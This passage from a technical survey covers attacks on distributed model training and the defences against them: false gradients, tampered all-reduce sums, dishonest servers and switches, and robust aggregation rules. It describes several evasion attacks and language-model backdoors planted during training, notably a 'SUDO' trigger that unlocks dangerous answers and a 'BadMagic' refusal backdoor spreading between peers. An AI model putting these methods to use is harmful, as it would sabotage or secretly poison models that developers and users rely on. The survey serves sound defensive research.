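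The proof assumes that the attacker knows the other gradients. A worker under a parameter server normally doesn't, but it can still do harm. If it sends −1,000 in the example, the average becomes −99.1. In a ring, workers learn something about the other gradients from the sums they receive. In the earlier ring of A, B and C, C is the last to add to the first number, so it receives the others' total before it sends anything on. Every worker is last for one chunk and can set that part of the gradient exactly.

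### Simple attacks and the checks that blunt them

Gorbunov and colleagues tested several simple attacks with 7 dishonest workers out of 16. In a sign flip, the attacker sends the opposite of its true gradient. In a random-direction attack, all attackers send large vectors in the same random direction. In a label flip, the attacker computes its gradient from wrong labels; for images in ten classes, numbered 0 to 9, the researchers replaced each label l with 9 − l. In the stale-gradient attack, the attacker sends a real gradient from 1,000 steps earlier. Attackers can also scale up any of these vectors.

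Three common measures offer some protection, though most training programs use the last two for other reasons:

- A norm check measures the length of each worker's gradient and rejects or shrinks any that exceeds a limit τ. If honest gradients also stay within τ, one attacker can shift the average by at most 2τ/n.
- Gradient clipping usually shrinks the *average* when it is too long.
- An adaptive optimiser such as Adam divides each parameter's step by the typical size of its recent gradients.

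Limiting gradient length protects training much better when the server applies the limit to each worker's gradient before averaging, rather than to the average. Suppose nine workers send (1, 0) and the tenth sends (−9, −1000). The average is (0, −100). Clipping it to length 1 gives (0, −1), a step of normal length that points entirely in the attacker's chosen direction. If the server clips each worker's gradient to length 1 before averaging, the result is about (0.9, −0.1), which is close to the honest (1, 0).

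| Attack | Norm check on each worker | Clipping the average | Adaptive optimiser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign flip at normal size | No effect | No effect | Restores much of the lost speed if most workers are honest |
| Scaling up by a constant factor | Stops it | Limits the length of the step | Cancels most of the extra length |
| Large vector in a random direction | Stops most of it | Limits the length but keeps the false direction | Keeps a false direction |
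| Flipped labels | Little effect | Little effect | Little effect |
| Stale gradient | Little effect | Little effect | Little effect |

Gorbunov and colleagues multiplied the sign-flipped and random-direction vectors by 1,000. They note that vectors this large would expose the attackers immediately, and that they deliberately ignored their size to test the defence.

The entry for sign flips follows from counting workers. If k of n workers flip the signs of their gradients and all true gradients are the same, the average shrinks to (n − 2k)/n of its true value. With two attackers among eight workers, it shrinks by half. Adam divides by the recent size of the gradient, which has also halved, so the step returns close to its normal length. Real gradients differ from worker to worker, so the average still becomes noisier.

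Adam can also prolong the effect of an attack. Suppose a parameter's gradient is steadily 1 and an attacker raises the average to 1,000 for a single step. With its usual settings, Adam then treats large gradients as typical and makes smaller updates. Fifty steps after the attack, updates are only about 5% of their normal size, and they take about 5,800 steps to return to half. Clipping the average before it reaches the optimiser prevents most of this slowdown.

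The easiest attack may be to send "not a number", the value computers use for undefined results such as 0/0. Any sum that includes it is also undefined, so one such entry can ruin every copy of the model. Many training programs protect the model by skipping any step where this happens, but an attacker who sends the value at every step can then stop all progress.

### Wrecking or slowing a run

One corrupted worker can ruin a training run in practice. In *AGGREGATHOR*, Damaskinos, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2019) trained an image classifier in TensorFlow with 19 workers and a parameter server. When one worker used corrupted data and the server simply averaged the workers' gradients, training diverged, meaning the model got worse instead of settling down.

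*SENTINEL* gives recent figures for a Llama 3 language model with 0.6 billion parameters. The researchers split it into 16 pipeline stages with eight workers each, two of them dishonest, and a quarter of the dishonest workers attacked at a time. The table shows the loss after 5,000 steps without a defence. The loss measures how badly the model predicts unseen text. A model that assigned equal probability to every token in Llama 3's vocabulary would score about 11.8.

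| Attack on the gradients | Final loss |
|---|---|
| None | 3.82 |
| Sign flip | 3.89 |
| All zeros | 3.94 |
| Random sign changes in 10% of entries | 3.99 |
| Random values | 9.60 |
| Gradients from 100 steps earlier | 10.16 |
| All ones | 10.63 |

The first three attacks slowed the model's learning, while the last three prevented nearly all of it. A loss of 3.99 instead of 3.82 means the model typically gives the correct next token about 16% less probability. An operator with no clean run for comparison could easily blame the data or the settings. *SENTINEL*'s own detector missed every sign flip and random sign change in the gradients.

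The attackers in this experiment falsified the gradients that pipeline stages pass to each other, not the ones that workers average. A false value still reaches the average, because earlier stages compute their own gradients from it, but the two kinds of attack can differ in strength. Sending stale gradients, for example, was among the most damaging attacks here, but Gorbunov and colleagues left it out of their test with ALBERT, another language model, because it had so little effect. This is probably because an old average still points roughly towards lower error, whereas an old message between stages was computed from different text.

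Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning over Ring-All-Reduce Distributed Computing*, attacked plain ring all-reduce with 20 dishonest workers out of 100. Their results also depended on the task. Random noise raised the error of a simple clothing classifier from 19% to 27%, but on CIFAR-10, a harder set of photographs in ten classes, it raised the error from 24% to 89%, close to the 90% expected from random guessing. Flipped labels had no effect on the clothing task and raised the CIFAR-10 error to 31%. Subtler attacks, designed to pass rules that filter out extreme gradients, also harm plain averaging, and one raised the error on the clothing images to 54%.

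### Planting a hidden behaviour

A backdoor makes a model misbehave only when its input contains a secret trigger, such as a particular word, so ordinary tests can miss it. Fang and colleagues' backdoor succeeded in 94% of attempts with the clothing images and raised the ordinary error only from 19% to 20%. On CIFAR-10 it succeeded in 89% of attempts but raised the error from 24% to 47%, which an operator would notice.

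An attacker who knows how the parameters should change can plant a backdoor directly through the average. To add a vector v to the parameters under the simple update rule, one worker adds

−n · v / η

to its honest gradient. Averaging divides this by n, and the update multiplies it by −η, which leaves exactly v. The added vector may be large enough for a norm check to catch, but the attacker can spread it over many steps.

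Ersoy, Blagoev and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Attacks on Decentralised Post-Training*, show how well small portions work. They divided a Llama 3.2 model with one billion parameters into four pipeline stages and gave the attacker only the second, which never handles the text itself. The attack had two phases:

1. Before the run, the attacker trained a private copy of the model to answer dangerous requests whenever the prompt ended in the word "SUDO". It changed only the second stage, and recorded the difference between the changed and the original parameters.
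2. During the run, which trained the model on conversations about finance, the attacker added a tenth of that difference to its stage every 25 steps.

The validation loss hardly changed. With the trigger, the model answered 94% of the dangerous requests, against about 20% after the same training without an attack. After safety training, which taught the model to refuse such requests, the trigger still worked more than 60% of the time. When the attacker instead added the whole difference at the start, safety training removed the backdoor. The attacker changed its own stage's parameters directly, without averaging, so a job that averages several copies of each stage would dilute the change unless the attacker enlarged it.

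A backdoor can also spread to participants who never see a poisoned example. *Backdoor Mitigation in Decentralized LLM Fine-Tuning* (Biswas, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulation in which 16 participants adapted language models of 7 and 8 billion parameters with LoRA, averaging their LoRA matrices with their neighbours' in each round. One attacker trained its own copy to refuse any request containing the word "BadMagic". Without a defence, the attacker's neighbours came to refuse 48% to 63% of such requests on average, depending on the model and the data. In one setting, the worst-affected honest participant reached 78%, compared with 5% without an attacker. The refusal rate stayed close to normal for the first twelve rounds, so a check during those rounds would have missed the backdoor.

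An attacker may be able to do damage with a correctly computed gradient by putting poisoned examples into its own batch. Attestation of the training program would not reveal this. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) shows that the number of poisoned examples needed hardly rises as models and datasets grow. In a run that uses a billion examples, one worker among 1,000 supplies a million, so diluting each worker's share does not make large jobs much safer.

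### Altered sums in ring all-reduce

In a ring, the effect of altering a sum depends on the phase. Suppose again that A, B and C hold (1,2,3), (4,5,6) and (7,8,9), and that the attacker wants to change the first number. The table shows that number at each step around the ring.

| | Honest run | B alters a partial sum during reduce-scatter | A alters the finished sum during all-gather |
|---|---|---|---|
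| B sends C the sum so far | 5 | **−31** | 5 |
| C adds 7 and sends A the result | 12 | −24 | 12 |
| A forwards the result to B | 12 | −24 | **−24** |
| Average that A uses | (4, 5, 6) | (−8, 5, 6) | (4, 5, 6) |
| Average that B uses | (4, 5, 6) | (−8, 5, 6) | (−8, 5, 6) |
| Average that C uses | (4, 5, 6) | (−8, 5, 6) | (4, 5, 6) |

When B alters the partial sum, all three workers receive the same wrong average. They would have received that same average if B's own first number had been −32 instead of 4, so the measurements above also apply to this kind of tampering.

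An altered sum is harder to trace than a false gradient sent to a parameter server. C receives only −31 and cannot tell whether A sent −35 or B added −32. If A's records show that it sent 1, B can claim that it received −35. Digital signatures on the messages would settle that dispute, but B could still insist that −32 was its true gradient, and disproving this would require recomputing the gradient from B's batch.

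A ring also weakens norm checks. A server that limits the norm of each gradient to τ prevents one attacker from shifting the average by more than 2τ/n. In a ring, nobody sees the individual gradients, and the sum of honest gradients can have a norm as large as nτ. Checking only the sum's norm would therefore let the attacker shift the average by up to 2τ, n times as much.

Tampering during all-gather makes the workers' copies of the model diverge. With a learning rate of 0.1, A and C lower their first parameter by 0.4 while B raises its own by 0.8, so the copies differ by 1.2. Even if A tampers only once, this gap never closes under the simple update rule, because later updates are the same for every worker. The workers then average gradients computed on different models. In a ring of 64, the first worker to receive a finished chunk can pass a false version to 62 others.

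Rank 0's copy of the model usually matters most, because many programs save only that copy. An attacker who feeds false values to rank 0 alone can corrupt the saved model while the other workers' copies remain sound. If the job restarts, every worker loads the corrupted version.

The workers can detect divergence with little overhead by comparing short fingerprints of their parameters. In the example, B's fingerprint would differ from the other two, although that alone doesn't show whether A sent a false number or B changed its own copy. This check doesn't detect tampering during reduce-scatter, because all the copies still agree.

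In butterfly all-reduce, the peer that combines a slice can send different results to different peers, such as 12 to one and −24 to another. In fully sharded training, a dishonest worker can change the parameters it stores for the others, so it has the powers of a dishonest parameter server over its share of the model.

Neither Fang and colleagues nor *SENTINEL* tested tampering during all-reduce. Fang and colleagues assume that attackers falsify their gradients beforehand but then add and forward values honestly, which they say a separate integrity system can ensure.

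### A dishonest parameter server

A dishonest server can change the model directly, without disguising the change as a gradient. In the three-worker example, it should subtract 0.1 times (4,5,6) from the parameters, but it can subtract anything else, ignore one worker's gradient, or replace the whole model. It can also send B a different model from the one it sends A and C. The workers have no record of the correct parameters, and a worker that sees only its own gradient cannot calculate what the update should have been. If the workers compare their models, they will detect tampering only when the server sent them different versions.

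The usual remedy is to run several servers, so that honest ones can outvote or outweigh dishonest ones. *Genuinely Distributed Byzantine Machine Learning* (2019) presents a method that tolerates up to a third of the servers and a third of the workers being dishonest. This protection adds considerable overhead because each worker has to exchange gradients and models with several machines. *Garfield* (2020), a system for testing such methods, showed that tolerating dishonest servers adds more overhead than tolerating dishonest workers.

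Even an honest server offers little protection if workers can write to its memory. Damaskinos and colleagues point out that, because TensorFlow let any machine in a cluster run operations on any other, one dishonest worker could keep overwriting the shared parameters with values of its choice. It wouldn't need to know the other gradients or the learning rate, and its changes would bypass any norm check or filtering rule. In TensorFlow's own example, workers also updated the shared parameters directly during normal training.

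Damaskinos and colleagues changed TensorFlow so that the parameter server rejects operations that other machines define or try to run on it. Only the server then controls how gradients change the model. Systems that send gradients by RDMA need a similar restriction, because a worker with write access to the parameters could bypass the averaging there too.

### Switches that add gradients

NVIDIA reports that the second version of SHARP, its feature for adding up gradients inside network switches, doubled all-reduce bandwidth and made training of the language model BERT 17% faster. The switch in effect becomes a small parameter server that keeps no model. If A, B and C send their gradients to one switch, it should return (12, 15, 18) to all of them. A compromised switch could return (−24, 15, 18) instead. Sending this to everyone has the effect of a false gradient, while sending it only to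 B makes the copies of the model diverge. In either case, every worker would have behaved correctly according to its own records. Ordinary encryption between workers can't prevent this, and neither can the basic version of the encrypted all-reduce by Chrapek and colleagues, which hides the gradients but doesn't protect the sum.

An intruder who can load a new program onto a programmable switch can change the calculation itself, while a switch with fixed arithmetic circuits leaves fewer options. *Scaling Distributed Machine Learning with In-Network Aggregation* (2019) describes SwitchML, which performs the addition with programmable switches on ordinary Ethernet. SHARP uses fixed circuits in InfiniBand switches.

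SHARP has controls for clouds shared by several customers. According to NVIDIA's manual, the administrator sets a secret 64-bit key for the Aggregation Manager, the program that organises the switches. Switches then drop management messages that lack the correct key and report the attempt. A separate key for each job prevents one customer from sending such messages in another's name. These keys protect only the commands that set up the additions. Workers can't use them to check that a sum is correct, and they don't protect against the cloud provider, which controls both the switches and the secret key.

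An attacker could also get in through the management software. NVIDIA supplies the Aggregation Manager with UFM, its software for managing InfiniBand networks. Cyber Security News' *NVIDIA UFM Vulnerability Let Attackers Escalate Privileges* (2024) reports that the company disclosed a flaw in UFM in November 2024, with a severity score of 8.8 out of 10. Because authentication was weak, an attacker could send malformed requests to UFM's management interface to gain privileges and tamper with data. The article doesn't describe any attack on gradient sums. In a cluster with one owner, keeping that interface on a closed network removes most of the risk from outsiders, but an intruder who is already inside may still reach it.

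## Can a parameter server filter out false gradients?

A parameter server can limit the damage from a minority of false gradients by replacing the plain average with a rule that outliers can't dominate. Such rules work well against crude attacks but protect much less against attackers who keep their false gradients within the normal variation among honest ones, and in some tests they did worse than averaging. The server can do better if it takes each worker's past gradients into account, or if several workers compute the same gradient, but repeating the computation can make training several times slower.

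### Averaging, the median and the trimmed mean

Suppose five workers send the numbers 1.0, 1.1, 0.9, 1.0 and −50 for one parameter, and only the last is false. The other four average 1.0.

| Rule | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | (1.0 + 1.1 + 0.9 + 1.0 − 50) / 5 | −9.2 |
| Median | Middle value of −50, 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1 | 1.0 |
| Trimmed mean | Drop the lowest and highest values: (0.9 + 1.0 + 1.0) / 3 | about 0.97 |

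If the attacker sent −5,000,000 instead, the median and the trimmed mean would stay the same. The trimmed mean is slightly too low because the false value could be at either end, so the server trims both and also drops the honest 1.1. Blanchard and colleagues proved that one worker can control any linear rule, but their proof doesn't apply to the median or the trimmed mean because neither is linear.

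Robust aggregation means combining gradients by a rule that limits the influence of a minority of false ones. Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization*, give a formal definition. Suppose a share δ of the workers is dishonest, and the squared distance between two honest gradients is at most ρ² on average. A rule is robust if the expected error satisfies

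‖output − honest average‖² ≤ c · δ · ρ²

for some constant c and for every δ up to a stated maximum. They also prove that no rule can guarantee an error below δρ², because the server doesn't know which workers are honest. An attacker's room for manoeuvre therefore depends on ρ, the amount by which honest gradients differ from each other.

### Six common rules

In the table, x_1 to x_n are the gradients from n workers, m of whom are dishonest. The last column gives the largest m that each rule's guarantee allows when n = 25.

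| Rule | What the server computes | Limit | Out of 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinate-wise median | For each parameter, the median of the n values | m < n/2 | 12 |
| Trimmed mean | For each parameter, the average of the n − 2m values left after dropping the m largest and m smallest | m < n/2 | 12 |
| Geometric median | The vector v that minimises ‖v − x_1‖ + … + ‖v − x_n‖ | m < n/2 | 12 |
| Krum | The gradient x_i with the smallest sum of squared distances to its n − m − 2 nearest neighbours | n > 2m + 2 | 11 |
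| Bulyan | n − 2m gradients chosen by a rule such as Krum; then, for each parameter, the average of the n − 4m values nearest their median | n ≥ 4m + 3 | 5 |
| Centred clipping | v + (1/n) · Σ (x_i − v) · min(1, τ/‖x_i − v‖) | m ≤ n/10 | 2 |

The median and trimmed mean treat each parameter separately, so their output can combine numbers from many workers, whereas Krum returns one worker's entire gradient. An attacker can exploit this because a large change to one parameter hardly affects the distance between two long vectors. Suppose two honest gradients with a million parameters typically differ by 0.01 per parameter. The distance between them is 0.01 × √1,000,000 = 10. If an attacker adds 5 to a single parameter, 500 times the normal difference, the distance rises only to √(100 + 25), or about 11.2.

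Bulyan closes this opening by checking each parameter after choosing the gradients. *FedGraM* (2025) gives its final step for parameter i as

G[i] = (1/β) · Σ X[i], with β = n − 4m

where the sum covers the β chosen values closest to the median. The price of this second check is the lower limit on dishonest workers.

Centred clipping starts from a reference vector v, normally the result of the previous step. The server takes the difference between each worker's gradient and v, shortens any difference longer than τ to length τ, and adds the average of the differences to v. In the five-worker example, with v = 1.0 and τ = 0.2, the differences are 0, 0.1, −0.1, 0 and −51, and clipping turns the last into −0.2. Their average is then −0.04, so the result is 0.96. With n workers, one worker can move the result by at most τ/n. An ordinary norm check measures each gradient's distance from zero, so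 it needs a higher limit, which lets an attacker move the result further.

### Hiding among honest gradients

All these rules treat closeness to the other gradients as a sign of honesty. Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg (2019), in *A Little Is Enough*, exploited this with an attack that makes small changes to every parameter. For each one, the attackers estimate the honest workers' mean μ and standard deviation σ from their own correctly computed results. They don't need to spy on anyone, because all workers draw similar data. All the attackers then send

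μ + z · σ

where z is small enough for the false value to look ordinary. Suppose 24 of 50 workers are dishonest. They need two honest values beyond theirs to form a majority of 26 and make their own value the median. In a normal distribution, 96% of values lie below μ + 1.75σ, so Baruch and colleagues set the maximum z for this case at 1.75. They used smaller values in their tests to allow for estimation errors.

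In one test, 51 workers trained an image classifier on the CIFAR-10 photographs. About 20% of them were dishonest and used z = 1. The workers sent updated parameters instead of gradients, but the same rules can combine either. Without an attack, the model reached 59.6% accuracy. The third column is calculated from the reported drops. These must be relative, since accuracy can't fall by 66 percentage points from 59.6%.

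| Rule | Relative drop in accuracy | Approximate accuracy left |
|---|---|---|
| Plain mean | 28% | 43% |
| Trimmed mean | 45% | 33% |
| Bulyan | 52% | 29% |
| Krum | 66% | 20% |

The plain mean did best because it averages the false values with all the honest ones. If 20% of workers shift a value by one standard deviation, the mean shifts by only 0.2 standard deviations. The trimmed mean removes honest values that would have offset the shift.

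Krum is especially vulnerable because it scores gradients by their distances from one another. If the errors of honest gradients are independent, the squared distance between two of them is about 2dσ², where d is the number of parameters. The squared distance between a false gradient and an honest one is about (1 + z²)dσ², so the two distances are about equal when z = 1. But the attackers all send the same vector, so the distance between any two false gradients is zero. This gives the attackers lower scores than the honest workers, and Krum uses a false gradient for the whole update.

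Bulyan can increase the attackers' share of the gradients. With 12 attackers among 51 workers, it keeps 27 gradients, up to 12 of which may be false.

The same method can plant a backdoor. With 24% dishonest workers and much smaller changes, Baruch and colleagues taught the CIFAR-10 model to assign images with a bright square in the corner to one chosen class. The backdoor worked on 81% of test images with the trimmed mean, 84% with Bulyan and 95% with Krum, but only 7% with plain averaging. A stronger version of the attack on handwritten digits worked against averaging too, succeeding on 100% of the images with the square.

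### Reversing the direction of progress

A combined gradient can be close to the honest average and still point the wrong way. Xie, Koyejo and Gupta (2019), in *Fall of Empires*, argue that a guarantee should concern the direction as well as the distance. If g is the true gradient, training needs the inner product

⟨g, output⟩ ≥ 0

The inner product multiplies the matching entries of two vectors and adds up the results. If this sum is negative, the update tends to increase the model's error.

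Suppose three honest workers send −0.1, 0.1 and 0.3, which average 0.1, and two attackers send −4 and −2. The median of all five values is −0.1, which came from an honest worker but has the opposite sign to the honest average. The attackers would get the same median with any two values below −0.1, however extreme.

An attack on Krum has to be subtler. Suppose six honest workers send 0, 0.02, 0.14, 0.26, 0.38 and 0.5, which average about 0.22, while three attackers all send −0.1. Krum scores each value by adding up the squared distances to its four nearest neighbours, then selects the value with the lowest score. For −0.1, the other two attackers add nothing, and the honest values 0 and 0.02 add 0.01 and 0.0144, for a score of 0.0244. The honest value with the lowest score is 0, at 0.0304. Krum therefore selects −0.1 and moves the parameter in the wrong direction.

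This attack becomes easier towards the end of training, when the true gradient is small but random differences between batches remain. Xie and colleagues prove that 12 dishonest workers out of 25, the worst case for the median, can reverse the median's expected direction if every entry of the true gradient is smaller than σ/√12, or about 0.29σ.

The experiments trained on CIFAR-10 with 25 workers, 12 of them dishonest when the server used the median and 11 when it used Krum. Each attacker sent the average of the honest gradients multiplied by −ε. The median failed when ε was 0.1 or 10, and training with it stalled even when the attackers sent only zeros. Krum failed when ε was 0.1, 0.5 or 1 but withstood the attack when ε was 10. Because the attackers knew the honest gradients and made up nearly half the workers, these tests don't show what a single compromised machine could achieve.

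### Using each worker's history

Small attacks do lasting damage because their effects add up. Suppose an honest worker's value differs from the true gradient by about 1 at each step, sometimes too high and sometimes too low, while an attacker's value is always 1 too high. The attacker looks normal at any single step. Over 100 steps, though, the honest worker's errors mostly cancel, leaving a total of about √100 = 10, while the attacker's add up to 100.

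A server that looks at each step separately can't use this difference. Karimireddy and colleagues prove that it affects every rule whose result would stay the same if workers swapped identities at each step, including the median, trimmed mean, geometric median, Krum and Bulyan. For any such rule, some training problem exists where the final error is at least of the order of

δσ²/μ

Here μ measures how sharply the error rises away from the best parameters. More training doesn't remove this error.

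Their remedy is worker momentum. Each honest worker keeps a running average of its gradients and sends that instead of the latest one:

m_i ← β · m_i + (1 − β) · g_i

With β = 0.9, random errors shrink to √(0.1/1.9), or about 23% of their original size, once the average has settled. A steady attack of 1σ doesn't shrink, so it lies more than four standard deviations from the honest average. The attackers can reduce it to 0.23σ to hide again, but then they do less damage. Momentum that the server calculates after combining the gradients doesn't help in this way, because the false values have already affected the result.

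Centred clipping suits these running averages because they change slowly, which makes the previous result a good reference. One round of clipping per step is often enough. Its computation grows in proportion to the number of workers, while Krum and Bulyan have to compare every pair of workers' updates.

Karimireddy and colleagues trained an image model on CIFAR-10 with 25 workers. Eleven were dishonest in the inner-product attack and five in the others, which included "A Little Is Enough" and flipped labels. Momentum generally improved all five rules they tested. Centred clipping did best in almost every test and, against the two subtle attacks, was nearly as accurate as training without attackers. Its proof covers only up to 10% dishonest workers, compared with 44% in the inner-product test. The proof is also very loose, with a constant c of 4,000, so the experiments support the method more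 strongly than the guarantee does.

Momentum works as a defense only if the same workers remain dishonest. If attackers could control different workers at every step, no method could eliminate the remaining error. Karimireddy and colleagues suggest registering participants in advance, but in a training run that anyone can join, an expelled attacker can return under a new name.

### Models with many parameters

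Small changes also add up across parameters. If attackers shift the combined gradient by 0.1 in each of d parameters, it moves a total distance of 0.1√d, which is 1 for 100 parameters and 100 for a million.

*Attacking Byzantine Robust Aggregation in High Dimensions* (Choudhary, Kolluri and Saxena, 2023) compares the worst error that different aggregation rules allow when a share ε of the gradients is false. For a model with d parameters, the error of the median, trimmed mean and geometric median can grow in proportion to √(εd). Stronger filters limit it to about √ε, regardless of d. Both figures are multiples of the honest gradients' largest standard deviation in any direction.

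The stronger filters look for attackers who push together:

1. The server finds the direction in which the gradients vary most.
2. If the variation is no greater than expected from honest workers, it averages the gradients and stops.
3. Otherwise it removes the gradients that lie far out in that direction, or gives them less weight, and starts again.

A group of attackers can send gradients that look normal for each parameter but together create unusual variation in one direction across all the parameters. Taking the median of each parameter separately can't detect this.

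Finding that direction exactly takes about d³ operations for a gradient with d parameters, or 10^18 for a million parameters. Practical versions therefore split each gradient into chunks and filter each chunk separately. Choudhary and colleagues' attack, HiDRA, exploits this by causing nearly the largest possible error in every chunk. If each of k chunks moves by a distance s, the whole gradient moves by s√k, so a million-parameter gradient split into chunks of 1,000 moves about 32 times as far as any single chunk.

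With 20% of the vectors corrupted, the HiDRA attack reduced accuracy from over 80% to below 10% in several tests. Earlier attacks in the same setting had reduced it by less than 5%. Choudhary and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the filter and how much variation it allows.

The filters' computing time may be a smaller problem in data-parallel training than in federated learning. Choudhary and colleagues note that approximate methods can find the direction in roughly n²d operations. For n = 64 workers and d = 1 million parameters, that is about four billion operations, which a modern GPU can do in well under a second. Filtering becomes slow when the server combines vectors from many thousands of participants.

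*A Practical and Secure Byzantine Robust Aggregator* (2025) presents a filter in response to HiDRA. Its running time is almost proportional to the amount of data, so it doesn't need to cut gradients into chunks. In the paper's experiments, the filter neutralised many existing attacks and reduced accuracy only slightly when there was no attack. Because HiDRA broke earlier filters by exploiting a shortcut in their implementation rather than a flaw in their mathematics, the new filter also needs to be tested against attacks designed specifically for it.

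### Honest workers that look like attackers

Some robust rules, such as taking the median, harm training even when every worker is honest. Suppose 25 workers each send either +1 or −1 with equal probability. The average is usually close to 0, but the median is always +1 or −1. Skewed values cause a similar error because the median ignores how far the extreme values lie from the middle. In one distribution described by Karimireddy and colleagues, the mean is 1.5 and the median is about 1.26, and collecting more gradients doesn't remove the difference.

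A filter can suppress honest gradients when rare examples make them unusual. In an experiment with 16 honest workers and handwritten digits, half the images belonged to one class, a quarter to another, and so on. Each worker used one image per step. Rules based on the median or geometric median reached only 75% accuracy, the combined share of the two largest classes, because they ignored the other eight. Centred clipping and the trimmed mean didn't have this limit. Karimireddy and colleagues warn that language tasks often produce the kind of extreme gradients that cause such failures.

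If workers hold different data, the server can't always tell false gradients from honest ones. Suppose eight workers send 1 and two send −1. The correct average is 1 if the two are attackers, but 0.6 if they are honest workers with unusual data. The server receives the same ten numbers in both cases, so no rule can be right in both. Waiting for more steps doesn't help because the difference between the workers' gradients persists.

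*Byzantine-Robust Distributed SGD* (2026) gives a lower limit for this error. Let κ be the squared error of the combined gradient divided by the average squared distance of the honest gradients from their own mean. With b dishonest workers among n, no rule can guarantee a κ below

b / (n − 2b)

For 25 workers, this limit is 0.33 with five attackers, 2 with ten and 12 with twelve. A rule may therefore tolerate attacks from almost half the workers in theory and still produce a very inaccurate gradient. According to *Coded Robust Aggregation for Distributed Learning under Byzantine Attacks* (2025), most leading rules limit the error only in relation to the largest deviation among the honest messages, so their guarantees depend on the most unusual honest worker.

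In *Byzantine-Robust Muon*, Malinovsky, Demidovich and Richtárik (2026) measured how differences between workers' data affect training with 25 workers, eight of them dishonest. Under an inner-product attack, a CIFAR-10 model reached 69.1% accuracy when the workers held very different mixtures of images, 86.9% when the mixtures were more similar, and 90.1% when they were nearly equal.

Workers that draw random examples from a common dataset avoid much of this problem, because their gradients are the same on average even though they differ at any one step. In Malinovsky and colleagues' theory, the part of the error that comes from different data disappears when workers share a dataset. Larger batches and momentum reduce the remaining random differences. For example, making each batch four times as large halves the random error.

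This favours a company that trains on its own cluster or in a rented cloud, because it can distribute the examples at random. Hospitals that train on their own patients' records can't. The organisers of an open run can assign public data at random, but a dishonest volunteer may train on something else. Rare examples can still cause trouble with a shared dataset if the batches are very small, as the test with handwritten digits showed.

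### Computing every gradient several times

If the workers share a dataset, the server can also give the same examples to several of them and compare the gradients they return. If two workers return one gradient and a third returns another, the server uses the one that two workers returned. Because the server checks for agreement rather than unusual values, it accepts an honest gradient from rare data and rejects one that has been falsified only slightly.

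Voting works only if honest workers return exactly the same numbers, so tiny rounding differences between machines could split the vote. The server can instead group nearly equal answers, but an attacker can then make changes smaller than the permitted difference.

Konstantinidis and Ramamoorthy compare three systems that use redundancy. DRACO recovers the exact gradient that the job would have computed without attackers. To withstand q dishonest workers, it needs at least

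r = 2q + 1

copies of each calculation, so that honest answers always form a majority. One attacker requires three copies, five require 11, and 100 require 201. With the same number of workers and examples, each worker does r times as much work. The requirement depends on the number of attackers and not on their share, so tolerating 10% of a large cluster quickly becomes unaffordable.

DETOX uses fewer copies and tolerates some wrong votes. It divides the workers into groups, has every worker in a group compute the same gradient, takes a vote in each group, and then applies a robust rule to the winners. With 15 workers in groups of three, two attackers in the same group can control its vote. This is unlikely if the attackers are spread at random, as DETOX assumes, but easy to arrange if they can choose which workers to compromise. DETOX's proofs also require that fewer than one worker in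 40 be dishonest.

ByzShield, Konstantinidis and Ramamoorthy's system, avoids fixed groups. It cuts the batch into 25 parts and gives each of 15 workers five of them. Three workers compute each part, but no two workers share more than one part, so two attackers can outvote the honest worker on at most one. The server then calculates the coordinate-wise median of the 25 winning gradients.

The table shows the largest share of gradients that attackers can falsify if they choose their positions in advance. Each part has three copies, except in the last column, where each worker computes a different gradient.

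| Dishonest workers out of 15 | ByzShield | Groups, as in DETOX | No repetition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4% | 20% | 13% |
| 3 | 12% | 20% | 20% |
| 4 | 20% | 40% | 27% |
| 5 | 32% | 40% | 33% |
| 6 | 48% | 60% | 40% |
| 7 | 56% | 60% | 47% |

Redundancy can therefore make matters worse. Even under ByzShield, six or more attackers can falsify a larger share of the gradients than they could without redundancy.

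Konstantinidis and Ramamoorthy also trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10 with 25 workers and five copies of each calculation. Under the strongest attacks, ByzShield was on average about 20% more accurate than the alternatives. When nine attackers sent reversed gradients, DETOX fell to 10% accuracy, the level of random guessing, while ByzShield still learned well. Multi-Krum, a version of Krum that uses several gradients instead of one, did better than ByzShield in that test, although it does not repeat any calculation.

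The extra work made training slower. With three attackers using "A Little Is Enough", a full run took 3.14 hours with the ordinary median, 4 hours with DETOX and 10.81 hours with ByzShield. DETOX and ByzShield both gave each worker five times as many examples, but a ByzShield worker also sent five gradients per step instead of one. Much of ByzShield's slowdown therefore seems to come from communication and from combining the gradients. These machines trained on CPUs, and the balance between computation and communication could be different on GPUs, which compute much faster.

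### Language models and newer optimisers

Most of the experiments above used small image models and simple updates. Developers usually train large language models with optimisers such as AdamW, a variant of Adam, or more recently Muon. Muon treats the parameters of each layer as a matrix and adjusts the update so that it has about the same strength in every direction of that matrix. Like clipping the average, this limits the length of a false step but doesn't correct its direction.

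Malinovsky and colleagues combined the Muon optimiser with worker momentum and the geometric median. In their image tests, the server first averaged the workers' vectors in pairs, which reduces random differences but lets one attacker spoil an honest worker's contribution. Five of the 25 workers were dishonest. Under an attack that adapted to the training, a ResNet-18 model reached 74.0% accuracy with Muon and 41.3% with the next best optimiser in the main comparison, which used only the sign of each number. Without an attack, Muon reached 88.0%.

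The attack seriously reduced accuracy on some classes, which an operator who watched only the average could miss. Accuracy on the worst of the ten classes fell from 72.4% without the attack to 25.1% with it.

The amount of momentum also affected accuracy, but more momentum didn't always improve it. The table shows Muon's accuracy under the same attack for different weights on the newest gradient.

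| Weight of the newest gradient | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0.03 | 51.0% |
| 0.1 | 74.0% |
| 0.3 | 82.7% |
| 1 (no momentum) | 73.4% |

With a weight of 0.03, each worker's average contains many gradients from older versions of the model. That may explain the low score in a run of only 500 steps.

In another comparison, the geometric median clearly outperformed the mean only against a strong attack. In all 12 tests with milder attacks, the mean matched or beat it. Malinovsky and colleagues then let the attackers try four false gradients against the server's rule at each step and send the most harmful one. Accuracy fell from 88.7% to 10.0% with the mean, and from 88.1% to 36.5% with the geometric median. The geometric median prevented a complete failure, but the resulting model would have been of little use.

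The language model had 38 million parameters and was trained on short children's stories. Seven workers were honest and two were malicious. The measure was perplexity per byte, which is lower when a model predicts text better and equals 1 for perfect prediction.

| Optimiser | No attack | Vectors pushed in a false direction | Reversed gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muon | 1.875 | 1.938 | 1.876 |
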